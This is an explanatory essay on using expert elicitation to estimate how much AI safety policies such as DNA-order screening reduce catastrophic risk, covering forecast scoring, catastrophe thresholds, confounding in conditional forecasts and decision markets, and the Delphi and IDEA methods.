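# Can Expert Elicitation Credibly Estimate How Much a Policy Reduces Catastrophic AI Risk?

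## Measuring how much a policy reduces a risk

Expert elicitation means using a set procedure to ask experts for numerical judgements about their subject, usually probabilities. Environmental and climate agencies have long used it where the evidence is insufficient. Researchers now also use it to study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI). They ask experts how likely a catastrophe is, and how much less likely it would be if a government or company adopted a particular safety policy.

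A government that wants to lower the chance that someone uses AI to help start an epidemic might have the staff and political support to start with only one measure. It could require AI developers to build in safeguards that make their models refuse to help with dangerous pathogens, or it could require companies that make DNA to order to check who their customers are and what they want. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies both as critical choke points in the making of an AI-enabled bioweapon. Harvard's Belfer Center recommends that licensed auditors enforce safeguards in the most capable models and that every DNA order longer than 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA) be screened.

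A road agency can find out whether speed cameras work by counting crashes with and without them. Nobody can do this for AI-assisted epidemics that kill on a large scale, because none has happened. Three years without such an epidemic rule out only annual risks above about 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A government would have to count events for well over a thousand years under each policy to tell a 1% annual risk from a 0.5% one.

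Elicitation substitutes for the missing counts. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, defines it as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity or process", and warns against treating it as a cheap replacement for research. Morgan considers it justified when a decision cannot wait for the science. Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010), in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, similarly describe the result as a temporary summary of limited knowledge that policy can provisionally rely on.

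A probability obtained this way expresses a person's degree of belief, given all their evidence. It must still obey the laws of probability, and where there are many repeated events, it should approach their observed frequency. Researchers ask for numbers because words are too imprecise. Morgan reports an exercise in which members of a US Environmental Protection Agency advisory committee assigned probabilities to words such as "likely". The lowest probability they thought "likely" could mean varied between members by four orders of magnitude.

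### Absolute and relative reductions

The baseline risk is the probability of the catastrophe if nobody adopts the policy. Some studies use "baseline" differently. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, it means the experts' unconditional forecast, which already accounts for any policies they expect.

A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome given that some other event happens. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives an everyday case: if the Democrats win the next election, how does that change the chances of a stock market crash? To estimate what a policy does, researchers usually collect two conditional forecasts, one with the policy and one without, and compare them. (The difference equals the policy's causal effect only if the two imagined worlds are otherwise alike.)

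If p₀ is the risk without the policy and p₁ is the risk with it, the absolute reduction is p₀ − p₁, in percentage points. The relative reduction is (p₀ − p₁) / p₀, the share of the original risk that the policy removes. A fall from 10% to 5% and a fall from 2% to 1% are both relative reductions of 50%, but the absolute reductions are five points and one point.

When two policies address different risks, the two measures can put them in opposite orders. The numbers below are invented.

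| Policy | Risk it addresses | Without policy | With policy | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | AI-assisted epidemic | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.6 points | 60% |
| Security rules for AI developers | Attack on infrastructure with a stolen model | 4.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 point | 25% |

Screening achieves a much larger relative reduction, but in a thousand possible futures it would prevent six catastrophes, while the security rules would prevent ten. If the two catastrophes would be equally bad and the two policies cost the same, the government should start with the security rules. The relative and absolute measures cannot rank two policies differently when both address the same risk, because both relative reductions then have the same denominator.

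The relative reduction is useful when people disagree about the size of the risk. One expert may put the risk of a catastrophe at 10% and another at 0.1%, while both think a given policy would halve it. Their estimates of the absolute reduction (5 percentage points and 0.05 percentage points) would then differ by a factor of a hundred. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation* reports a similar pattern in medical trials, where relative measures of a treatment's effect are on average more consistent than absolute ones. But relative measures also persuade people more than they should. Clinicians are more willing to prescribe a drug described as cutting the risk of death "by 50%" than one described as cutting it from 2% to 1%, though the effect is the same. An estimate of a policy's effect should therefore include p₀ and p₁, so that readers can calculate both measures.

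### Scoring forecasters

Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance occur. But well-calibrated forecasts aren't always useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

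The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If a forecaster gives 80%, 30% and 10% to three events and only the first happens, the squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, and the Brier score is 0.14 / 3, or about 0.047. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely gets the best expected score by saying 70%, so the score gives forecasters no reason to shade their answers.

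For rare events, the Brier score barely separates accurate forecasts from inaccurate ones. If each event in a set has a true probability of 1%, a forecaster who always says 1% can expect a score of 0.00990, while one who says 0.1%, ten times too low, can expect 0.00998. It would take about two thousand resolved questions of this kind to distinguish that gap from chance, and we will not have that many about AI catastrophes. Policy effects are even harder to score because only one of the two conditional forecasts can be checked against an outcome. If the government adopts screening, nobody learns what would have happened without it.

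Many studies question superforecasters, generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, alongside subject experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) uses the term for people who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, and for a smaller number who did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081 for superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of yes/no questions about matters such as economic data, conflicts and sports records.

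AI systems have since caught up on this sort of question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports several whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. In a separate contest, professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but the margin was not significant (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). These results don't show how well either group forecasts a catastrophe decades away. Superforecasters earned their reputation "over short time horizons", according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and Alexander lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters.

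### What a question must fix

Morgan teaches elicitation with the example of asking a colleague how long it takes to drive to the airport. Before the colleague can answer, the two have to agree that they mean normal traffic, with no major accident and no ice storm. A question about a policy requires agreement on many more points. The table lists five for DNA screening, with invented details.

| What to fix | Loose wording | Wording that two experts would read alike |
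|---|---|---|
| Content and enforcement | "DNA screening" | Sellers must screen every order over 50 nucleotides and verify the customer; a regulator sends test orders each year and can close sellers that fail |
| The alternative | "Compared with doing nothing" | Voluntary screening continues as now, and no other new biosecurity law passes |
| Outcome threshold | "A catastrophic epidemic" | An epidemic that people caused with substantial help from AI and that kills more than 1 million |
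| Time horizon | "In the coming years" | Between 1 January 2028 and 31 December 2032 |
| Who complies | Left open | All sellers in the United States, the European Union and Britain; sellers elsewhere do as they choose |

The last row is easy to overlook. If one forecaster assumes that every seller obeys the law and another assumes that half of them ignore it, their estimates will differ even if they agree on all the biology. A researcher can stipulate the level of compliance or ask the experts to predict it. Stipulating it makes the question simpler, but the answer then describes a law that works as intended, and real laws don't work quite as intended.

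Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, wants forecasts of AI risk to be as precise as prediction market contracts. The paper's worked example asks for the probability that a biological incident kills at least 1 million people anywhere in the world by June 2029 if OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. Access to GPT-7 must also have been a necessary or substantial contributing factor. Without that clause, an attack might count even if its planners had used the model only to book flights. Abaluck grants that forecasts of what would happen under different regulations matter more for decisions than forecasts of the risk on the current path. But because they depend heavily on the details of each regulation, the proposal relies on forecasts of the current path. Those can show that some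 action is needed, but not which action to take.

Other researchers have deliberately left the policy vague. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address those risks. The researchers kept the second description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would anchor answers to a number that even experts could not interpret in practice. They acknowledge that different experts may therefore have had different packages of policies in mind. The gap between the two scenarios thus measures what experts expect from a sensible effort in general,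 not the effect of a particular law. A similar problem arose outside AI in *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, an elicitation on two flame retardants, where the experts disagreed even about what counts as a policy action.

### Thresholds for a catastrophe

Studies of AI risk also set very different thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) alone uses two.

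| Source | What counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, epidemic study | A human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | The year 2028 |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or harm on a similar scale to, for example, democracy or privacy | Late 2025 to late 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, major harm event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | To the end of 2050 |
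| Forecasting Research Institute, global catastrophe | More than 10% of the people alive die within five years | To 2030, 2050 and 2100 |

Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, 8,000 times the number in the first row. The last two rows show how much this difference matters, because the same panel answered both questions in the same survey. The median expert gave the smaller event a 62% chance by 2050, and gave the larger event a 1% chance if AI progresses slowly and a 5% chance if it progresses rapidly.

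Estimates of catastrophic AI risk can differ widely between studies partly because the studies use different definitions. Saeri and colleagues report a mean probability of 21.5% that dangerous AI capabilities lead to catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives 0.08% or 1% for a global AI catastrophe by the same year, depending on the pace of progress. Some of that gap may be real disagreement, but we cannot tell how much from these figures.

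Thresholds that combine deaths with money are especially hard to interpret. If $100 billion in damage is as catastrophic as 1 million deaths, each death is equivalent to $100,000, and the financial threshold is probably much easier to meet. Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, so five such years would pass $100 billion if an expert counted accumulated losses. The scale that MIT FutureTech published for the study by Saeri and colleagues also leaves a gap between "severe" financial loss, which stops at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" loss, which starts at $100 billion, so an expert has to guess where a $50 billion loss belongs. Saeri and colleagues caution that the levels may not match across kinds of harm.

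Differences in time period are easier to correct for than differences in death toll. A constant annual risk of 0.3% comes to about 1.5% over five years (1 − 0.997⁵). No such formula converts the probability of 100,000 deaths into the probability of 1 million. Experts would also have to estimate how often an epidemic that passes the first threshold goes on to pass the second.

### Level, change and ranking

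Experts can misjudge the level of a risk and still correctly estimate how much a policy changes it. A bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too heavy still gives the right weight loss. Similarly, a panel that overstates a risk threefold, both with and without the policy, would get the relative reduction right, though its estimate of the absolute reduction would be three times too large.

It is just as possible to know the size of a risk but not how much a policy would reduce it. A seismologist may know the chance of a major earthquake quite well but have no idea whether builders will obey a new building code. Morgan advises that the more an outcome depends on individual and social behaviour, the more one should ask whether anyone has the expertise to predict it. The effect of an AI policy depends on the behaviour of companies, regulators, and attackers who will look for a way round it.

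Ranking policies is a third task, and can be easier or harder than the other two. A panel that overstates every risk by the same factor will still rank policies correctly by absolute reduction, but it may rank them wrongly if its errors differ from one risk to the next. In the invented example above, suppose the epidemic risk without screening is really 2% rather than 1%, and screening still removes 60% of it. Screening then reduces the risk by 1.2 percentage points, which ranks it above the security rules.

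Each task also needs its own kind of test. A good record of forecasting elections and wars is some evidence that a forecaster can judge how likely such events are, but weak evidence that they can estimate a policy's effect. A better test of that is to compare forecasters' predictions of policy effects with later measurements, ideally from randomised trials. The test for rankings is whether forecasters put several policies in the right order, even if they got the size of every effect wrong. A ranking is enough for a government that has already decided to fund either model safeguards or DNA screening, at equal cost. If the government is still asking whether either is worth the money, it needs to estimate the absolute reduction, which also requires an estimate of the level of the risk.

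## Why a conditional forecast can misstate a policy's effect

The difference between the risk forecasts with and without a policy equals the policy's causal effect only if adoption is not evidence about anything else that affects the risk. It usually is, because governments adopt policies in response to conditions that can also affect the risk.

P(catastrophe | policy adopted) is the probability of a catastrophe in those futures where the government adopts the policy, whatever led it to do so. P(catastrophe | do(policy)) is the probability if someone puts the policy in place regardless of the circumstances, without changing anything that happened beforehand. The "do" notation comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causation. *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* illustrates the difference with stained fingers. Smoking stains the fingers and causes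 lung cancer, so the stains predict a higher risk of cancer, but scrubbing them off would not lower that risk. A randomised trial of scrubbing would measure the probability with "do", if everyone complied.

The mistake is easy to make even with good data. *A structural causal framework for interventions on evolutionary accumulation models* warns cancer researchers against predicting the effect of blocking a mutation by looking only at tumours that lack it. Those tumours differ in other ways too, because the mutation and other changes in the tumour have common causes.

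### A policy that halves the risk and looks harmful

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a warning incident, such as a failed attack in which an AI model gave the attackers real help. The government adopts a safety policy with probability 60% after an incident and 10% otherwise. Without the policy, the risk of a catastrophe is 10% after an incident and 1% otherwise. The policy halves the risk in both cases. The table covers 10,000 such futures.

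| | Policy adopted | Policy not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| After an incident | 1,200 futures, 60 catastrophes | 800 futures, 80 catastrophes |
| No incident | 800 futures, 4 catastrophes | 7,200 futures, 72 catastrophes |
| Total | 2,000 futures, 64 catastrophes (3.2%) | 8,000 futures, 152 catastrophes (1.9%) |

A forecaster who knows all of this and answers the conditional questions exactly as asked will put the risk at 3.2% with the policy and 1.9% without it. The policy appears to raise the risk by more than two thirds because the forecaster is mostly comparing dangerous futures with safe ones. An incident came first in 60% of the futures with the policy and in only 10% of those without it.

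To find the causal effect, put the policy into all 10,000 futures, and then take it out of all of them. With it, there are 100 catastrophes after incidents and 40 without one, which comes to 1.4%. Without it, there are 200 and 80, or 2.8%. The conditional and causal figures for the policy use the same two risks, 5% after an incident and 0.5% otherwise. Only the weights differ:

- P(catastrophe | policy adopted) = 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 0.5% = 3.2%
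- P(catastrophe | do(policy)) = 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1.4%

The conditional forecast uses the probability of an incident given that the government adopted the policy, while the causal forecast uses the unconditional probability of an incident.

If the government had not adopted the policy in the 2,000 futures where it did, the risk in those futures would have been 6.4%. The policy therefore cut their risk by 3.2 percentage points, but their risk without it would have been 4.5 points higher than in the other futures. In this example, a policy would have to remove more than 70% of the risk to look helpful in the conditional forecasts.

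The causal comparison a government needs depends on when it decides. If it must decide before it knows whether there will be an incident, it should compare 2.8% with 1.4% (assuming the policy doesn't change the chance of an incident). If an incident has just happened, it should compare 10% with 5%.

### When adoption is good news

The bias can also make a useless policy look effective. Suppose that half of all possible governments are competent, and that competent governments adopt a policy 80% of the time and the others 20%. The risk of a catastrophe is 1% under a competent government and 3% under any other, and the policy has no effect on it. The conditional forecasts are then 1.4% with the policy and 2.6% without it. A reader who mistook this difference for the policy's effect would conclude that it cuts the risk by 46%.

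Companies' choices can similarly make a conditional forecast misleading. Abaluck's worked example concerns the risk if OpenAI releases a model without enhanced safeguards, but a company might do that because its own tests had found little danger.

Sometimes the outcome, or an early sign of it, causes the policy. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight imagines a climate treaty that has no effect on emissions. If emissions rise, the weather becomes frightening and voters demand the treaty, so emissions are more likely to rise in futures with the treaty than in those without it. Dynomight also discusses a real play-money market whose prices in 2022 implied an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and a 5.4% chance if it did not. These prices fit two explanations. Traders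 may have thought that a no-fly zone would lead to clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft, that leaders bold enough to declare one would take other risks as well, or both.

If a question asks about a decision next month and an outcome two years later, the outcome cannot have caused the decision. But as Dynomight points out, something earlier can still have caused both, as the warning incident does in the worked example. An AI law might pass because an incident frightened legislators, which would make the law look less effective than it is, or because the government is unusually capable, which would make it look more effective. There is no reason to expect these two biases to cancel.

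### Letting bets choose policies

Most of the argument about this problem concerns decision markets, which use conditional bets to choose between options. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, traces the proposal to an article he published in 1999. He later called its application to government "futarchy".

A company considering dismissing its chief executive could open two markets in its own future share price. Bets in one count only if the company dismisses the chief executive, and bets in the other count only if it doesn't. Traders get their money back from the market whose condition isn't met. If the shares trade higher in the dismissal market, the board dismisses the chief executive. A government could decide whether to pass a law in the same way, using a measure of national welfare instead of a share price.

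Hanson recognised early on that the prices could mislead, and called this "decision selection bias". In *Conditional Markets*, he explains that if traders expect the board to act on information the traders don't have, the prices may favour a decision that contradicts what the traders know. He thought the problem was uncommon. To address it, he suggested letting decision makers and their advisers trade, telling traders when the decision will be made, and using the prices from just before it.

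On 29 January 2004, for example, prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets implied that John Edwards would win 55% of the two-party vote in the US presidential election if the Democrats nominated him, and that John Kerry would win 50% if they nominated him instead. This did not mean the Democrats should have nominated Edwards. He had only about a 15% chance of the nomination, and probably could have won it only if he campaigned very well or public opinion shifted towards his message. Either would also have helped him in the general election. The economists Wolfers and Zitzewitz concluded that conditional markets leave "the usual problem of disentangling correlation from causation".

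*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, published in 2015, gives an example in which the choice of president has no effect on the risk of a nuclear attack. Before an election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush, there are seven equally likely worlds. In two of them, North Korea attacks the United States with a nuclear weapon, whoever is president. Clinton is on course to win in three worlds and Bush in the other four, and one world in each group ends in an attack. The causal risk is 2/7 for both candidates, but the conditional risk is 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush does. Voters who followed a prediction market's conditional forecasts would elect Bush, which would not reduce their risk.

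One reader objected that the difference disappears once everyone knows whether Kim is still in power. The risk is 1/2 under either president if he is, and zero if he isn't. That is correct, but the traders have to bet before they know. Hanson describes the same sequence, in which traders set a price, new information comes out, and then someone decides. Much of the dispute is about how often real decisions follow that sequence and whether anyone can prevent it.

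### The coin market

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* suggests one solution, which is a binding promise that the market price alone will determine the decision, so that no official can act on private information. Dynomight later used an example with two coins to argue that this is not enough.

Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if their coin lands heads. When trading ends, the organisers flip the coin with the higher price and refund all bets on the other. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but a trader should pay more for coin B if traders will learn which side it lands on before trading ends. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organisers will flip it, and the contract will pay $1. Otherwise, its price will fall and the trader will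 get a refund. A buyer of B has little chance of losing money, so its price should rise towards $1.

Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and revealed the truth about coin B 24 hours before the close. Hanson reports that until then traders had bid B far above A, as Dynomight predicted. The prices were right afterward, so anyone who looked only at the closing prices would have chosen well.

Dynomight replied with a version in which the closing prices can be wrong too. Each day the organisers draw a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, they end the trading at once; if it is 2, they reveal the truth about coin B; otherwise they do nothing. Trading is thus equally likely to end before the truth comes out or after it. If u is the fair price of a contract on B, then

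u = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × u)

where the final term is the refund. This gives a price of about 74 cents, against 60 cents for coin A, so if trading ends early the organisers flip the wrong coin. The mistake costs only one percentage point here, but by the same arithmetic coin B gets the higher price whenever its chance of being the heads coin exceeds 43%.

Hanson accepts that the prices in both versions are badly biased and that it would be a mistake to act on them. He proposes letting no information come out between the last price and the decision. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the organisers can hold a new market just before each possible moment, with "wait" as a third option. That would work for coins, but it is much harder for a parliament that debates an AI law for a year while incidents happen and ministers receive secret briefings. The parliament would have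 to vote immediately after trading ended, and the people with the secret information would have to trade.

### Whether the ranking survives

Some defenders grant that individual prices can be wrong but argue that the best option still gets the highest price. They might give the example of a market in treatments for a cancer patient, where amputating a leg is the best choice only if the scans show something unusual. Traders can safely bid up the amputation contract while its price is far below the highest, because the surgeons probably won't amputate and the traders will get their money back. If the price came close to the highest before the scans, traders would sell for fear that the surgeons would amputate. Their selling would lower the inflated price before it led to a needless amputation.

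This defence works only if traders know that no more news will come between their bids and the decision. Traders in the coin market with the random closing date don't know that, and the worse coin wins.

The defence also requires whoever trades last to be honest, but *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that lying can earn them more. In its example, a company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever has the better chance of turning a profit according to the final forecast. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. The last forecaster agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. The company pays forecasters for improving the forecast for the option it chooses. If this forecaster is honest, the company will choose wind, and the forecaster will earn nothing because they left the wind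 figure unchanged. If the forecaster corrects the solar figure but falsely says that wind has no chance, the company will choose solar, the worse investment, and pay for the correction.

The forecaster in this example lies because the forecast determines which of the two predictions will be checked, not because of confounding. Chen and colleagues prove that forecasters have a reliable reason to be honest about every option only if the decision maker might choose any of them, whatever the forecasts are. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) also notes that a rule of always choosing the option with the best forecast can fail to reward honesty, whichever scoring formula the organisers use. Chen and colleagues suggest instead asking one expert for a recommendation and paying according to the outcome. With the right payments, the expert does best by recommending the option the decision maker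 would prefer. The decision maker then learns which policy to choose, but not how much it reduces the risk.

### Deciding some cases at random

If a lottery decides whether the government adopts a policy, adoption is not evidence about incidents or competence, so the conditional probability equals the causal one. Dynomight describes a way to get this benefit without randomizing every decision. The decision maker rolls a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, traders get their money back and the decision maker chooses freely, using the prices as a guide. If it lands on 20, the bets count and a coin flip settles the decision. Traders can make or lose money only when the coin decides, so they have reason to price the causal effect.

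The bets need to be cancelled in every case not decided by coin flip. If the government in the worked example decided 5% of cases by coin flip but let every bet count, the conditional forecasts would barely change, from 3.2% and 1.9% to about 3.0% and 1.9%.

*No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* defends decision markets by proposing a version in which 0.1% of decisions are made at random and bets on the rest are void. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news.) Traders would put little work into bets that rarely count, so the sums at stake have to be a thousand times larger. An organiser who would normally spend $10,000 to attract traders would have to offer $10 million, but would pay it only one time in a thousand, so an insurer might cover it for about $10,010. Critics reply that somebody still has to set aside large sums that could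 be earning interest elsewhere.

The bigger obstacle is the promise to decide at random. A company might let a lottery decide which of a thousand minor projects to fund. But a legislature would have to commit to passing or rejecting an AI law on a coin flip, even if only rarely, and traders would have to believe it. The method also cannot cover decisions that belong to someone else. For example, an AI company that wants to know how a new law would affect its risks cannot make parliament decide at random.

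Instead of a lottery, Hanson has suggested counting bets on an election only if the result is very close. Small accidents then decide who wins, much as a coin flip would. Dynomight thinks the idea is good but imperfect, because a narrow result can itself change what happens next, for example if the losing side refuses to accept it.

### The 2026 objection

A broader objection, from January 2026, is that decision markets cannot estimate causal effects once anyone acts on the prices, even if the decision depends only on those prices and no official has secret information.

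Suppose a prediction market decides whether to build an enormous bronze statue as a monument to prosperity. National welfare will be 100 if the economy does well and 90 if it does badly, with equal chances, and the statue would lower it by 1 in either case. Building the statue would therefore lower expected welfare from 95 to 94. But suppose traders expect the market to approve it in 80% of good economies and only 20% of bad ones. (These numbers are invented.) Expected welfare is then 97 given approval and 92 given rejection, so the market approves the statue. The traders' expectation is self-fulfilling, and a trader who bet on the causal effect alone would lose money. Conversely, the market may reject a helpful bailout because approval would suggest that a crisis is coming.

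The argument holds only if traders learn something about the economy from the approval that prices did not already reflect. This is most plausible when each trader has different information and hasn't yet traded on it. The critics acknowledge that the bias shrinks when traders already know the state of the economy well. If the last prices before the decision reflect everything the traders know, traders learn nothing new from the approval, and Hanson's remedy works. But nobody can be sure that a given market has reached that point, and governments would most want to use these markets when information is scattered.

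The same critics reject the lottery, using the example of a contractor that bids up its own price to win a government contract in a market where only 1% of bets count. If officials follow the prices 80% of the time, the contractor usually wins the contract and seldom has to pay for its bad bets. The critics calculate that it could afford to stake almost 160 times what the contract is worth. The defenders answer that other traders would take the contractor's money if their own stakes grew in the same proportion.

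Manipulation is a serious worry, but it does not show that the lottery fails to isolate causal effects. The bets pay out only in cases the lottery decided, so an honest trader still does best to bet on the causal effect, whatever officials do with the prices. It is therefore too strong to claim that no system of payments can reveal causal effects while officials use the answers. A more defensible conclusion is that such a system needs a real lottery and a great deal of money, and that a government choosing an AI law is unlikely to provide the lottery.

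### Asking for the causal effect in a survey

A survey has no voided bets or refunds to distort the answers. An expert can report P(catastrophe | do(policy)) as easily as P(catastrophe | policy adopted), as long as they understand which one the researcher wants. The difficulty is writing a question that all the experts will read as causal. If the researcher later rewards accuracy only in cases where the government adopted the policy, the experts will have the same incentives as traders in a conditional prediction market.

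The table compares five wordings. The last column gives the correct answers in the worked example, if any warning incident happens before 2028.

| Wording | What it elicits | With policy / without |
|---|---|---|
| "If the government has adopted the policy by 1 January 2028" | The conditional probability, including whatever adoption suggests about earlier events | 3.2% / 1.9% |
| "If a lottery imposes the policy on 1 January 2028" | The causal effect of a policy that nobody chose | 1.4% / 2.8% |
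| "If the policy takes effect on 1 January 2028, with all else as it was until that date" | The causal effect, with the same history in both worlds | 1.4% / 2.8% |
| "If the bill passes by one vote" | Roughly the causal effect when support is evenly divided | Depends on how often close votes follow incidents, but the first figure is half the second |
| "If there has been an incident and the government then adopts the policy", with a matching question for no incident | A separate comparison for each history | 5% / 10% and 0.5% / 1% |

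The lottery wording is the cleanest in theory, but it asks experts to imagine an unusual situation. A law passed in the ordinary way has majority support, and probably a budget and a regulator who wants it to succeed. An expert may reasonably think that a law imposed by lottery would have none of these and would achieve less. That estimate would answer the question correctly but be too pessimistic for a government with the support to enforce the law.

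The wording "all else as it was until that date" avoids this problem and still holds the history fixed. It needs the date because a careful respondent who reads only "all else equal" may also hold fixed the things the policy is supposed to change, such as how thoroughly AI companies test their models, and then report no effect. The expert should keep everything before the date the same and let everything after it follow from the policy.

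Asking about each history separately makes the reasoning visible, but the number of questions grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no background conditions make 1,024 possible histories, and each needs one forecast with the policy and one without it. The researcher must also include every condition that influences both the decision and the outcome, and none that the decision influences. Dynomight makes this point about markets that try the same approach.

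The grammar of a conditional also affects which possibilities people consider. *Causal conditionals and counterfactuals* reviews experiments on sentences such as "if there had been a triangle then there would have been a circle". People who read one tend to think of the imagined triangle and circle and also of the actual absence of both. They do not think of the absence in the same way when the sentence begins "if there was a triangle". Asking experts what would have happened might therefore help them keep in mind both the world with the policy and the world without it, but they might still give the two worlds different histories.

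If experts on a panel interpret the question in two ways, their average answer can be misleading. Suppose that half the experts in the worked example answer the conditional question and half answer the causal one. The first half report that the policy raises the risk by 1.3 percentage points, and the others report that it lowers the risk by 1.4. The average estimate is then close to zero, even though the policy halves the risk. Experts could split this way over the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario of Saeri and colleagues, because the scenario doesn't specify what prompted the extra effort.

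### Whether respondents follow the instruction

The best evidence on this comes from political science. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) reports four survey experiments and focuses on an earlier study of whether people are less willing to attack democracies. Respondents read about a country developing nuclear weapons, described to some as "a democracy" and to others as "not a democracy", and said whether they would support an attack. The label also changed their beliefs about other things, such as where the country was. If respondents were less willing to attack the democracy, they might have been reacting to its form of government or to having pictured it in Europe.

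Dafoe and colleagues argue that respondents treat a detail in a scenario as evidence about everything that goes with it in the real world. A survey should then suffer from much the same confounding as a study of real events. They tested three ways to prevent this:

- Asking respondents to consider the scenario in the abstract, without thinking of real examples, was ineffective.
- Stating background details made beliefs more alike on those details and on others closely related to them, but not on the rest.
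- Describing a situation in which chance had settled whether the country was a democracy tended to make all background beliefs more alike, though it raised other problems.

The abstract instruction failed, which is a bad sign for any AI survey that relies on the phrase "all else equal". The other two results suggest that the lottery wording would help, and that separate questions about each history would also help, but only with the conditions they mention. But these respondents were giving their views on a military attack, not estimating probabilities. Experienced forecasters may be better at following an abstract instruction, or they may be worse because they have trained themselves to draw conclusions from every detail of a question.

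A researcher can check whether experts treat a policy's adoption as evidence about earlier events by using a placebo test. Dafoe and colleagues recommend these tests, which ask respondents about something that the experimental change could not have affected. A survey on AI policy could tell half the panel that the policy takes effect on 1 January 2028 and the other half that it does not, then ask everyone how likely it is that a warning incident happened before that date. In the worked example, experts who hold the history fixed will answer 20% in both versions. Experts who treat adoption as evidence of an earlier incident will answer 60% if the policy takes effect and 10% if it does not, and the researcher will know not to treat the difference between the two halves' risk estimates as the effect of the policy.

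## Methods for questioning and combining experts

Experts who interpret a question about a policy the same way can still give very different answers. A researcher has to decide whether to show the experts each other's answers, whether to give some experts more weight, and how to combine the answers into one estimate. In structured expert judgement, the researcher makes these decisions in advance.

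### The Delphi method

In an ordinary meeting, a senior or talkative expert can sway the others. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to avoid this. A typical Delphi study goes as follows:

1. The researcher sends every expert the same questions.
2. The experts answer privately and give their reasons.
3. The researcher summarises the answers and reasons, without names, and sends everyone the summary.
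4. The experts answer again, and may change their estimates.
5. The researcher repeats steps 3 and 4 for a set number of rounds, or until the answers stop moving, and reports the final median and spread.

*The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* (2015) describes weaker social pressure than in other group techniques as a major strength of the Delphi method. But some pressure remains, because an expert who answered 10% and learns that the group's median is 2% may lower their estimate just to be closer to the others. If the answers converge, the experts may have learned from each other's reasons, or the outliers may have given in to the pressure.

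Written summaries can also leave misunderstandings unresolved. Two experts with different assumptions about who will obey a law could complete three rounds without discovering why they disagree.

### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol adds a discussion to the Delphi method. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, explain that it grew out of Australian government requests for help with biosecurity decisions. They recommend 10 to 20 participants with varied backgrounds, because experience and publications are poor guides to who will give good estimates. The name stands for the four steps:

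- **Investigate.** Each expert researches the question and answers privately. For a probability, they give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then their best guess. Starting with the extremes keeps them from anchoring on the best guess.
- **Discuss.** The experts see everyone's answers under code names. A facilitator asks what could make the true value higher or lower, and helps them find out whether they have read the question differently. They don't have to agree.
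- **Estimate.** Each expert gives a second, private answer.
- **Aggregate.** The analyst combines the second answers, usually by taking their mean.

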